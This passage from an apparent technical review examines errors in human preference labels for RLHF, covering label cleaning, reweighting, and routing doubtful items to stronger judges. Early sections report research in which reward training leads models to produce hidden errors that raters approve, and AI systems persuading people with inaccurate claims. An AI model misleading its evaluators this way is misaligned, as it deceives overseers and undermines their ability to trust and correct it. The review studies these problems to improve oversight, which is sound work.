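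The critique gives good reason not to apply the 24-point figure to other systems. It doesn't show that the human results were wrong, because Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study. A model that answers 72% of questions correctly still gets 28% wrong, and nobody measured how often people would have approved those wrong answers. The critics also tested only one of the three experiments.

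In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues trained the models with the correct answers as the reward and had people judge the outputs for 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and false approval rose much less than it had with the flawed rewards. This suggests that the convincing mistakes came from the flawed rewards rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

### Where the errors go

Training favours whatever the reward model scores highly, including mistakes that raters can't see. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the standard formula for the result of ideal training with a penalty for moving too far from the original model:

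π_new(y | x) ∝ π_old(y | x) · e^(r(x, y) / λ)

Here π_old and π_new are the probabilities of response y to prompt x before and after training, r is the reward model's score, and λ is the strength of the penalty. A smaller λ lets the model move further towards high-scoring responses.

Suppose half of a model's responses are correct, 40% contain obvious errors, and 10% contain hidden errors. Raters approve 10% of the obvious errors and 85% of the hidden ones. The reward model has learned from such raters, so it gives correct responses and hidden errors a score of 2 and obvious errors a score of −1. With λ = 1, training has this effect:

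| | Before training | After training | After training, if accuracy can't improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 50% | 81% | 50% |
| Obvious errors | 40% | 3% | 8% |
| Hidden errors | 10% | 16% | 42% |
| Share of errors that raters approve | 25% | 73% | 73% |

The middle column describes a successful training run. The model makes far fewer mistakes, but most of the remaining ones are hidden, so the share of errors that raters approve nearly triples. The last column applies the formula only to the wrong responses, to roughly represent a model that lacks the information to be right. This case resembles the one Chandna and colleagues describe and does much more harm. A stronger penalty slows both the improvement and the shift toward hidden errors. With λ = 3, the accuracy in the middle column would be 67%, and raters would approve 40% of the errors.

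An audit made before training can therefore become outdated even if the raters don't change. In this example, the audit would show that raters approve 25% of errors. If the developer applied that rate to the trained model, whose error rate is 19%, they would expect about 5% of its responses to be mistakes that raters approve. The true figure is 14%. A classifier trained on the old responses to predict rater error may also fail, because its training data will have contained mostly obvious errors and few hidden ones. The developer needs to audit responses from the newest version of the model after each round of training.

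Testing the reward model on labels it hasn't seen won't reveal the raters' shared mistakes if the same raters produced those labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make this point about stress, but it holds for any bias that affects both sets of labels. Wen and colleagues add that developers who read a few outputs themselves can also be misled.

### More persuasive models

Wen and colleagues used small models from 2023, so their results can't show how well people judge current ones. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger systems, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In four experiments with 6,923 people, the AI systems tried to change someone's view on a policy question or persuade them to donate to charity. On policy questions, the systems moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters,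 even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared in advance.

The AI systems' advantage over human debaters seems to come from giving more information. They wrote an average of 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Across the experimental groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

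People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated only weakly (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were linked as strongly as accurate ones to people feeling that they had learned a lot. Preference raters who reacted this way would reward long, detailed answers whether or not the details were true.

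The comparison is limited because participants weren't rating answers and the researchers had instructed the AI systems to persuade them. The study therefore doesn't show that RLHF made the models persuasive or that paid raters would be as easily persuaded. The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, a shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. Such fading would do little to protect a developer's training labels, because raters record them within minutes of reading the response.

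### Raters who ask the same chatbot

Raters may also share mistakes because they get their answers from the same source, such as a chatbot. When Wen and colleagues trained their programming raters, they removed people who had submitted evaluations in the style of ChatGPT or been careless, which left ten of the 20 recruits. They also disabled copying so that raters couldn't paste the code into a chatbot. The problem therefore occurs in skilled rating work, but we can't tell how common it is because the researchers don't report how many people they removed for each reason.

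A chatbot can make each rater more accurate while making the group's errors harder to find. Suppose three raters are each right 80% of the time and err independently. Their majority is wrong on about 10% of comparisons, but all three are wrong together on only 0.8%. Now suppose they all copy one chatbot that is right 90% of the time. The majority is still wrong on 10% of comparisons, but the raters now always agree, so looking for disagreement reveals none of these errors.

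Easy gold items wouldn't reveal that raters are copying a chatbot either, since a capable chatbot can answer most of them. If the chatbot came from the same family as the model being trained, the labels might also favour mistakes the model already tends to make. Undisclosed chatbot use turns labels that should be separate opinions into copies of one opinion. A developer who wants a chatbot's verdict can ask for it directly and record it as such.

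### Stress as a possible shared cause

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that working conditions could shift many raters' preferences in the same direction. They hypothesize that people under sustained strain come to prefer responses that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation and do little to redirect the user towards practical help. Raters who work for the same company, on similar schedules and with similar distressing material, might all develop this preference.

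The paper explains how even a modest shift could affect a model. If a fraction f of labels come from raters in this state, and it raises their chance of choosing the sympathetic response by δ, the overall chance rises by f × δ. The paper assumes, for illustration, that f = 20% and δ = 15 points. A preference that would have split evenly then becomes 53% to 47%, and the gap between the reward model's scores grows by about 0.12. Under the formula for ideal training with λ = 0.1, the odds of the sympathetic response over the other one would increase 3.3-fold.

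There is also no direct evidence yet that the shift occurs. Researchers and journalists have documented psychological strain mostly among content moderators and people who label harmful material. Some of these workers may also compare chatbot responses, but public records don't show how often.

The proposed pilot study would use 200 prompts, split equally among traumatic experiences, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases. It would collect five responses to each from three successive versions of Tulu 3 8B, an open model, and measure features such as how early validation appears and how often the model redirects the user. If the measurements work, the emotional style should be stronger on distressing prompts than on neutral ones, and may differ between versions. This would only validate the measuring method, because deliberate design or different training data could produce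 the same pattern.

To test this hypothesis, researchers would need records of individual raters' choices over time. If it is correct, raters should prefer validating responses more as they see more distressing content. Stable preferences, after accounting for changes in the prompts and instructions, would be evidence against it. AI companies and their contractors hold these records, but outside researchers could run a controlled experiment with their own raters.

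## Does removing or downweighting flagged labels produce a better model?

Removing or downweighting flagged labels often raises the model's score, but a higher score doesn't show that the cleaning found the raters' mistakes. Most ways of treating a flagged label are different settings of one formula.

### One loss with two weights

Let d be the reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one. The loss for one label is then

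loss = −a · log σ(d) − b · log σ(−d)

The weight a pulls the model towards the recorded choice, and b pulls it towards the opposite choice. Ordinary training uses a = 1 and b = 0 for every label.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, give an example from Anthropic's data in which a user asks how to study efficiently for a test. One reply offers a paragraph of sensible advice, and the other says "That's a tough one." The crowdworker chose the second reply. Suppose that, partway through training, the reward model scores the chosen reply one point below the advice, so d = −1. The label then pushes d up with a force of a · (1 − σ(d)) − b · σ(d), and a negative result means that it pushes d down:

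| Treatment | a | b | Loss | Push on d | Where this label alone would take d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 0 | 1.31 | +0.73 | Up without limit |
| Exclusion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nowhere |
| Downweighting to 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.39 | +0.22 | Up without limit, but more slowly |
| Label smoothing by 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.11 | +0.53 | To 1.39 |
| Flipping | 0 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.27 | Down without limit |

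A downweighted label still pushes the score gap wider in favour of "That's a tough one", without limit, unless other labels outweigh it. Smoothing the label instead makes it act like five votes split four to one, so it stops widening the gap once the gap reaches ln(0.8/0.2).

The same weights work for DPO, which implicitly scores a response by how much more likely the trained model is to write it than the original model was. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) shows that wrong labels shift the score gap DPO learns just as they shift a reward model's.

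### Using reward models to flag labels

Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on Anthropic's labels, each with the data in a different random order, and averaged their values of d for each pair to get its reward gap. The gap was −5.86 for the question about studying and almost exactly zero for a pair of near-identical questions about a running routine. It was 9.16 for a pair in which the crowdworker preferred a refusal to a reply that gave out a singer's home address. About 25% of the training pairs had a negative gap, which means that the models on average scored the rejected reply higher even after training on these labels.

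The researchers then had GPT-4 relabel a separate set of pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 16% of the 500 pairs with the lowest gaps, 54% of the 500 closest to zero, and 96% of the 500 highest. If GPT-4 was right, flagging the lowest 500 would have 84% precision. The team's earlier report, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), found that the ten models' gaps varied most at the two extremes.

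The other method is the committee vote that Yeh and colleagues used on Anthropic's data. The developer flags a label if all, or more than half, of the outside reward models score the rejected response higher.

Both methods are partly circular, because the checking models were trained on labels like the ones they check. In the earlier example of 100 misleading comparisons, raters choose the worse response 90% of the time. A reward model trained on these labels would learn to prefer the response with the wrong dose, so the gap would be positive for the 90 wrong labels and negative for the 10 correct ones. Excluding the 10 flagged labels would leave only wrong ones, and flipping them would make all 100 wrong. An outside committee helps if its members were trained on labels from people who knew the right dose, but public reward models may have been trained on labels from raters who didn't know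 it either.

### Correcting Anthropic's labels

Wang and colleagues tested whether low-gap labels do harm by sorting the training data by reward gap and training a separate reward model on each tenth. The models trained on the lowest two tenths did worse than chance on held-out labels, and those trained on the next two did about as well as chance. Flipping the labels in the lowest fifth made that data about as useful as normal data.

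Their most elaborate method sets both weights from the reward gap, with a = σ(gap) and b = 1 − a. For the question about studying, a is 0.003, so the method almost completely flips the label. For the pair about running, a is 0.5, and for the home address it is almost 1.

The team then trained Llama-2-7B with the corrected reward models and used GPT-4-turbo to compare its answers with those of a model trained with ordinary RLHF. On 100 harmful prompts, the model trained after flipping won 66 comparisons and lost 10. On 100 requests for help, it won 20 and lost 20. The model trained with weights set by reward gap won 69 and lost 7 on harmful prompts, and won 24 and lost 16 on requests for help.

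Correcting labels doesn't explain all of the improvement. On Arena-Hard, where ordinary RLHF scored 50.0 by definition, the variant that flipped labels scored 55.2. A variant that corrected no labels, and only trained the reward model to give wider score gaps on clear-cut pairs, scored 53.8. Both variants also wrote longer answers than the ordinary model, which an AI judge may favour.

### PrefCleanBench

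PrefCleanBench, the benchmark that Yeh and Li built, compares 13 cleaning methods under the same conditions. They come from six ways of flagging data, most with several variants:

- GPT-4o scores both responses from 1 to 10 and flags the label if the rejected response scores higher.
- Eight reward models trained on the dataset itself supply the reward gap, and the method flags the 10% to 40% of labels with the lowest gaps.
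- A committee of six public reward models votes, and either a unanimous or a majority vote against a label flags it.
- A tagging model describes each prompt, and the method keeps the 6,000 most complex or most varied prompts.
- A language model measures how much the prompt helps it predict the chosen response, and the method removes pairs where it helps very little or too much.
- The last method compares that measure for the chosen and rejected responses and flags the pairs with the smallest difference.

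The four datasets differ in where their labels come from. Crowdworkers labelled the 160,800 training pairs in Anthropic's dataset and the 8,677 in HelpSteer2-Preference. GPT-4 labelled the 54,825 pairs in UltraFeedback. PKU-SafeRLHF, which has 72,996 pairs about safety, combines human and AI labels.

For each cleaned dataset, Yeh and Li first trained Llama-3-8B to imitate the chosen responses, then trained it with DPO for one pass through the data. A reward model that had played no part in the cleaning scored the answers:

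| Cleaning method | Anthropic | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Reward gap, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous committee, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous committee, flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
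| Majority of committee, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority of committee, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Keep complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |
| Keep varied prompts | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |
| Prompt's help with chosen response, remove | 3.97 | 3.84 | 6.24 | 5.83 |
| Difference in prompt's help, remove | 5.82 | 3.99 | 7.11 | 6.75 |
| Difference in prompt's help, flip | 5.33 | 4.07 | 5.23 | 5.50 |

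Cleaning lowered the score in 30 of the 52 cases. Only majority-vote removal raised it on all four datasets. This method also raised the score in 30 of 32 combinations of dataset and training algorithm. The algorithms included rDPO, which already corrects for random errors. Across five base models trained with DPO, majority-vote removal always helped on Anthropic's data and PKU-SafeRLHF, but helped in only half the cases on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2-Preference. Those two may have had fewer human mistakes left to remove, since GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback and NVIDIA had already discarded outlying votes from HelpSteer2-Preference.

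Removing labels beat flipping them in 16 of 20 comparisons. Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee had flagged and 50 that it hadn't. Many of the flagged prompts were greetings, vague questions, or requests to describe products without any information about them. Neither response to such a prompt is worth imitating, so flipping the label doesn't help. Some of the other flagged labels were correct, so flipping them made them wrong. On Anthropic's data, flipping the labels that the committee flagged did help, but flipping by reward gap did not. Wang and colleagues had also found that flipping worked on that data.

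The PKU-SafeRLHF results are harder to explain. Flipping the labels that a majority of the committee opposed halved the score, from 6.32 to 3.18. Removing only the labels that the whole committee opposed also roughly halved it, but removing every label that a majority opposed, including those opposed unanimously, raised it to 8.48. Bad prompts and wrongly flipped labels can't explain why the two removals had opposite effects, because neither removal flips any labels.

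Training on less data may explain some of the gains. On Anthropic's data, keeping 6,000 prompts discards about 96% of the pairs without looking at their labels, yet both versions of this method beat training on all the pairs. None of the 13 methods removes pairs at random, so the results don't show how much of the improvement comes from having less data.

Small differences between methods may also be due to chance. When PKU-SafeRLHF was filtered by the difference in the prompt's help, the score was 7.11 with 10% of the data removed, 6.32 with 20% and 6.93 with 30%. Majority-vote removal gained only 0.14 points on UltraFeedback, which is smaller than the differences between those scores.

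### What does a higher score say about human error?

Yeh and Li acknowledge that, without correct labels to compare against, they can't measure how many mistakes a method finds or how many correct labels it flags. They can only observe that the model trained on the cleaned data gets a higher score from a reward model or an AI judge.

Suppose raters chose short, correct answers over long ones that gave the wrong dose. If the committee and the final scorer both favour long answers, the committee will vote against the raters' labels. Removing these correct labels will then raise the language model's score, because the model will train on fewer examples of short answers winning and so write longer answers.

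Yeh and Li checked their result with two other reward models, which scored majority-vote removal higher than no cleaning in seven of eight comparisons. One of these models comes from the same series as a member of the committee, so it isn't a fully independent check. Yeh and Li also reported high agreement between GPT-4o's judgements and people's on 50 examples from Anthropic's data, but this shows only that GPT-4o and people mostly chose the same answers.

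The benchmark's other measure is the win-tie rate, the share of 200 test prompts on which GPT-4o rates the new model's answer at least as good as the old one's. Since ties count as successes, two equally good models would both score above 50% against each other. This may be why reward-gap removal had a win-tie rate of 68% on UltraFeedback while its average reward fell.

Accuracy on held-out labels can mislead as well. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the uncorrected reward model reached higher peak accuracy than the corrected ones on the original held-out labels, but lost this advantage after GPT-4 cleaned the test set. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) also reports that one model's test accuracy rose slightly as the researchers added label noise, even though its answers won less often.

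### How much random noise can training tolerate?

To know which labels are wrong, researchers can flip some at random themselves. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, did this with 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs and a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. They compared each trained model's answers on 2,000 prompts with those of a model that DPO had trained on the unaltered labels. A reward model picked the winners:

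| Training method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

DPO gets steadily worse as label noise increases, but it still learns something at 30% noise. In a separate test, *TLRS-DPO* (2026) reports that flipping 20% of labels lowered the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 8.7% for DPO and 2.9% for the paper's own method.

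The cDPO method smooths every label by the flip rate, which made matters worse here. The rDPO method uses a negative weight instead. If ε is the flip rate, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula equivalent to

a = (1 − ε) / (1 − 2ε) and b = −ε / (1 − 2ε)

At a flip rate of 20%, a is 1.33 and b is −0.33. Among five labels, four correct and one flipped, the weights towards the better response add up to 4 × 1.33 − 0.33 = 5, and those towards the worse response add up to 1.33 − 4 × 0.33 = 0. So on average, training has the same effect as it would with five correct labels. But the developer has to know the flip rate, and the correction fails if some kinds of question have a higher flip rate than others.

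Luo and colleagues' own method, RW-DPO, estimates a reliability w for each label and trains with

loss = −log(w · σ(d) + (1 − w) · σ(−d))

A label with w = 1 counts as usual, one with w = ½ has no effect, and one with w = 0 is reversed. A penalty keeps w at 1 unless the model clearly contradicts the label.

A method can apparently produce a better-scoring model without being good at finding wrong labels. RW-DPO kept its win rate above 50% although it flagged only 30% to 31% of the flipped labels. It also flagged 11% to 13% of the others, and at best half of its flags were right. The rival *PLC-DPO* (2026) did equally well, although its corrections were no better targeted than chance. When 20% of the labels were flipped, 20% of its total correction fell on them. Both methods also beat DPO when no labels had been flipped.

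Having only one label per pair limits how accurately any method can detect flipped labels. Suppose we know the true score gap d, and a label is as likely to be flipped as not. The best possible guess about whether it is flipped will still be wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), which is 27% for a gap of one point and 12% for two. Finding every flip among 20,000 labels would require gaps of about ln(20,000), or 10 points.

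Repeated rounds of training may make noise more harmful. In *TPMM-DPO* (2026), a model trained on clean labels improved from 58.2 to 63.9 over successive rounds of DPO, while a model trained at a noise level of 0.7 fell from 49.2 to 42.8 by the third round. The paper attributes this decline to accumulating noise. But if 70% of the labels were flipped, most of them were wrong, so more training would have made the model worse even if noise did not accumulate.

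Uniform random flips are also less harmful than real mistakes. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates raters who are right with probability σ(βΔ), where Δ is the true score gap and β is their skill. With β = 1, they are right 62% of the time when the gap is half a point and 95% of the time when it is three. Wu found that errors on close pairs did by far the most damage, so a method that tolerates 30% uniform flips may not tolerate 30% errors concentrated on close pairs. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) avoids artificial flips by collecting feedback from small language models and people short of time.

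### Building unreliability into the model

RW-DPO can correct a label only if the model has learned a preference that contradicts it. A developer who knows from another source that raters are unreliable on some questions can build that knowledge into training. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop paper by Singhal and colleagues, adjusts the Bradley-Terry model for how well a rater's feedback is likely to match what the rater values. In tests where raters were likely to be unreliable, the researchers found that the resulting preference models gave more weight to factual accuracy and other important qualities than existing methods did.

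*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes two general ways to add reliability to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A chosen over B) = q · σ(Δ) + (1 − q) · σ(−Δ)

P(A chosen over B) = σ(α · Δ)

Δ is A's score minus B's. In the first version, a rater reports the true preference with probability q and the opposite otherwise, so a rater with q = 0.7 never chooses the better response more than 70% of the time. This suits a rater who can't recognise a wrong dose, however dangerous it is. In the second version, a rater with a low α is less sensitive to differences but still chooses the better response reliably when the difference is big enough, as someone who skims might.

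The first version can overturn a majority. Suppose answer A contains the wrong dose and 74% of raters choose it. Ordinary training gives A a lead of 1.05 points over the correct answer. But if an audit has shown that raters report the right preference only 20% of the time on such questions, then A's lead, Δ, satisfies 0.74 = 0.2 · σ(Δ) + 0.8 · σ(−Δ), which gives Δ = −2.2. With the same votes, the reward model now scores the correct answer 2.2 points higher than A.

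With q = 0.8, the same equation gives Δ = +2.2. The votes fit both values of q equally well, so the developer needs reference judgements to choose between them. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* estimates workers' competence and the rewards together from comparisons alone, so it faces the same problem. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* models what evaluators believe about the AI's behaviour and analyses when their feedback remains ambiguous despite this.

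A reliability estimate can also be wrong. If raters struggle only with questions about doses, but the developer applies q = 0.2 to all medical questions, training will reverse thousands of correct labels.

### What exclusion removes

Filters flag labels on some kinds of question more often than on others. Suppose 100 of 1,000 labels concern hard questions, and a filter removes half of those and 5% of the rest. The share of hard questions falls from 10% to 5.5%, so the reward model has fewer training examples of the questions where it most needs them.

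Removing flagged labels can also exaggerate the majority's preference. Suppose raters prefer the brief answer in 800 comparisons and the detailed one in 200, and nobody is mistaken. The reward model should learn a reward gap of ln(800/200), or 1.39. If a committee biased towards brevity flags 150 of the minority's labels, removing them doubles the gap to 2.77. Yeh and Li warn that automated cleaning may remove minority viewpoints in this way. Filtering raters can have a similar effect. When researchers left out the less consistent raters, the majority's verdict on some harmful prompts changed.

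Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue for removing contested pairs in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*. Even when only 60% of people would prefer one response, the pair usually has a single vote, so training treats it as if everyone agreed. They trained a reward model on Anthropic's data, ranked pairs by the size of the gap between the two responses' scores, and kept those with the largest gaps. They ignored which response scored higher, so their filter removes close calls but would keep glaring labeling mistakes.

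GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with the responses that raters had originally chosen. The filtered and random columns give the best result among several filtering rates:

| Model | All data | Largest gaps only | Random subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 69.9% (40% of data) | 61.5% (70% of data) |
| Llama-2-7B | 80.1% | 89.8% (60% of data) | 80.5% (40% of data) |
| Mistral-7B | 64.3% | 75.0% (50% of data) | 68.8% (60% of data) |

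Selecting by gap beat random selection every time, although random removal accounts for about 4 of Mistral's 11 points. Lin and colleagues found the best trade-off when keeping 50% to 60% of the data. Performance generally fell with less data, and they suggest that the reward model had learned an oversimplified preference from the easy cases that remained.

### Does downweighting keep the signal?

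The usual alternative to excluding doubtful labels is to keep them at a lower weight. In the example about brief answers, giving the 150 flagged labels a weight of 0.3 produces a gap of ln(800/95), or 2.13. This is closer to the correct 1.39 than exclusion's 2.77, but it still exaggerates the majority's preference. On average, it has the same effect as excluding 70% of the flagged labels at random, except that every case stays in the data.

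It matters more whether the weight applies to the dissenting labels or to the whole question. If the developer gives all 1,000 labels a weight of 0.3, the ratio stays at four to one and the gap stays at 1.39, but the question has less influence on the rest of training. Reward gaps and committee votes can't single out a whole question by themselves, because they flag only the labels that contradict them. Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization, from *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, weights whole pairs, but it first reduces each pair's votes to a single verdict.

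PrefCleanBench tests only removal and flipping. Luo and colleagues offer a more direct comparison from simulations in which they knew the correct preferences. They flipped 10% to 40% of labels, either at random or according to a feature unrelated to the true preference, much as raters might be swayed by length. The total error covers both the strength and the direction of the learned preferences, while the direction error ignores strength:

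| Training method | Total error, random flips | Total error, feature-based flips | Direction error, feature-based flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 0.162 | 0.167 | 0.153 |
| Flipped labels, no treatment | 0.632 | 0.666 | 0.591 |
| Excluding suspicious labels | 0.410 | 0.560 | 0.576 |
| Reweighting with RW-DPO | 0.381 | 0.526 | 0.566 |

Reweighting flagged labels worked slightly better than excluding them, and both beat doing nothing. When a feature drove the mistakes, though, the models became more accurate about how strong people's preferences were but remained nearly as wrong about what people preferred.

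Both treatments worked much better when the researchers flipped 5% to 10% of labels, all on clear-cut pairs, as a careless rater might. RW-DPO found 95% of the flips, and 91% of its flags were right. Downweighting the flagged labels reduced the direction error from 0.150 to 0.092, and excluding them reduced it to 0.095. Both results are close to the 0.078 that correct labels gave. For slips on easy questions, it makes little difference whether a developer excludes the flagged labels or downweights them.

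## Can doubtful cases be sent to a better judge?

A developer can send an item with a doubtful label to a better judge and train on that judge's verdict, instead of excluding or downweighting the label. Better judges usually cost more, so the developer has to choose which items to send.

### The routing rule

An item is worth sending on when the expected reduction in error is worth more than the extra cost:

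(e₁(x) − e₂(x)) · L > c

Here e₁(x) and e₂(x) are the chances that the first and second judges are wrong about item x, L is the loss from training on a wrong label, and c is the extra cost of the second judgement.

Suppose raters have labelled 1,000 comparisons, and a reviewer with access to reference works charges $6 to judge one again. Each wrong label does $30 of damage. (All of these figures are invented.) An item is then worth sending if the reviewer is more than 20 percentage points less likely to get it wrong:

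| Kind of comparison | Items | Raters' error rate | Reviewer's error rate | Value of sending one item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests | 700 | 5% | 5% | $0 |
| Doses of medicines | 100 | 60% | 10% | $15 |
| Which joke most users would prefer | 200 | 45% | 40% | $1.50 |

Only the dose questions are worth sending to the reviewer at $6 each. Sending all 100 costs $600 and prevents $1,500 of damage. A developer who knew only the average error rates, 18.5% for raters and 12.5% for the reviewer, would value each review at $1.80 and send nothing. One who knew only where raters often go wrong would send the jokes too, spending $1,800 to prevent $1,800 of damage. The developer therefore needs to estimate both judges' error on each item, or at least on each kind of item.

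The cheap judge is often an AI model and the expensive one a person. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in TikTok comments, paid about $0.083 for each human label and $0.001 for each label from GPT-5.2. The damage from a wrong label is much harder to estimate in dollars. A developer who can't estimate it can set a budget instead and send the expensive judge the items with the largest expected reduction in error per dollar.

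### Asking people when the AI is unsure

Estimating both error rates takes a sample with labels from both judges and reference judgements. A simpler method is to send people the items on which the AI is least confident. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tried this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. "Complementarity" means that people and AI together do better than either alone.

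The AI rater searched the web and judged whether 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini were accurate. It judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of verdicts that matched the most common one. Carefully selected human raters had supplied the reference judgements.

The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of ordinary raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the raters were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Using the raters' verdicts on those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it was among the best on these same sentences, so the gain may be slightly overstated. When they repeated the experiment with more practised raters and the same threshold, overall accuracy was 90.3%.

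The method has worked less well on other tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested routing on questions about specialist knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and people 49.9%. The best routing method reached 69.3%, a gain too small for the study to distinguish from chance. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the AI's confidence did little to identify those questions. On the deception questions, its confidence was no better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones.

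In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) picked tasks that gave people more chance to contribute, such as judging whether an AI agent's plan was safe or whether a model was lying. Across 3,957 items, panels of three people were right on 62.5% and Anthropic's Sonnet on 65.3%. On 12.7% of all items, the panels were right and Sonnet was wrong, so a perfect router, which always picked the correct answer if either had given it, would have scored 78.0%.

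The actual routers captured almost none of this potential gain. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pairing, routing scored an average of 0.3 points below using the better judge alone, even when the best routing policy for each combination was chosen after seeing the test results.

A perfect router's score exaggerates what is achievable because it includes lucky guesses. If two people answered yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, a perfect router would score 75%, but no real router could beat 50%. Some of the 12.7% may come from such luck. The confidence measures were also weak. Sonnet's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUC of 0.73, and the AUC for agreement within the human panels was only 0.64.

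### Human corrections to AI labels

Routing can also reduce the cost of building a preference dataset. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, start with AI labels and pay people to correct the ones most likely to be wrong. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Targeted Human Feedback, has four steps:

1. A language model such as GPT-4o labels every pair.
2. A reward model trains on those labels, and the method ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with each label.
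3. The method automatically flips the labels that the reward model contradicts most strongly, and people label some of the other doubtful pairs.
4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated several times, and on the AI labels that look most reliable. The method leaves out many of the doubtful pairs, then returns to the ranking step.

On Anthropic's 2022 data, GPT-4o's labels matched the human ones 74.7% of the time. With human labels for 6% of the data, the reward model matched 89.6% of human labels on test pairs. On TL;DR, a dataset of summaries, agreement with human labels rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with 7% human labels. The researchers say this achieves the same alignment as a fully human-labelled dataset with 6% to 7% of the human effort.

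They also trained language models with DPO on the resulting labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each model's answers with those of a model that hadn't trained on preferences:

| Source of labels | Win rate, Anthropic data | Win rate, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with the same number of human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

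Choosing which labels to correct explains only part of this improvement. In a separate test on Anthropic's data, five rounds of the full method raised agreement with human labels from 75.0% to 87.7%. When the researchers neither repeated the human labels nor left out doubtful pairs, five rounds reached only 75.8%. People were still correcting labels, but their few corrections had little effect among so many AI labels.

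The percentages also measure agreement with human labels, whether or not those labels are right. If a crowdworker chose "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of study advice and GPT-4o prefers the advice, GPT-4o's label counts as a mistake. A higher percentage can therefore mean that the reward model has learned to reproduce raters' errors. The RLTHF paper suggests that RLTHF beat the fully human-labelled data because it filtered out noisy and biased human labels. If that is right, matching every human label shouldn't be the goal.

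The ranking is also circular in the same way as flagging by reward gap. If GPT-4o always favours long answers, the reward model will too, and will rank labels that favour long answers among the most reliable. As a safeguard, people check a sample of the labels that look most reliable, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data, or fewer than 100 labels in a dataset of 100,000 pairs. This is enough to notice that GPT-4o has misunderstood the whole task, but probably not that it is wrong about doses.

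Missed errors also affect how much human review is needed. In *ACT as Human* (2025), an AI checker chooses which AI labels people should review. If 20% of the labels were wrong, a perfect checker would send only those to people. The actual checker missed some errors, so models trained on the corrected data did slightly worse. Adding 10% to the review budget nearly closed the gap on four of six datasets and narrowed it on the other two.

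### Sending hard pairs to a stronger AI judge

The better judge can also be another AI model. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on NVIDIA's human preference data and sent the comparisons it was uncertain about to DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before giving a verdict.

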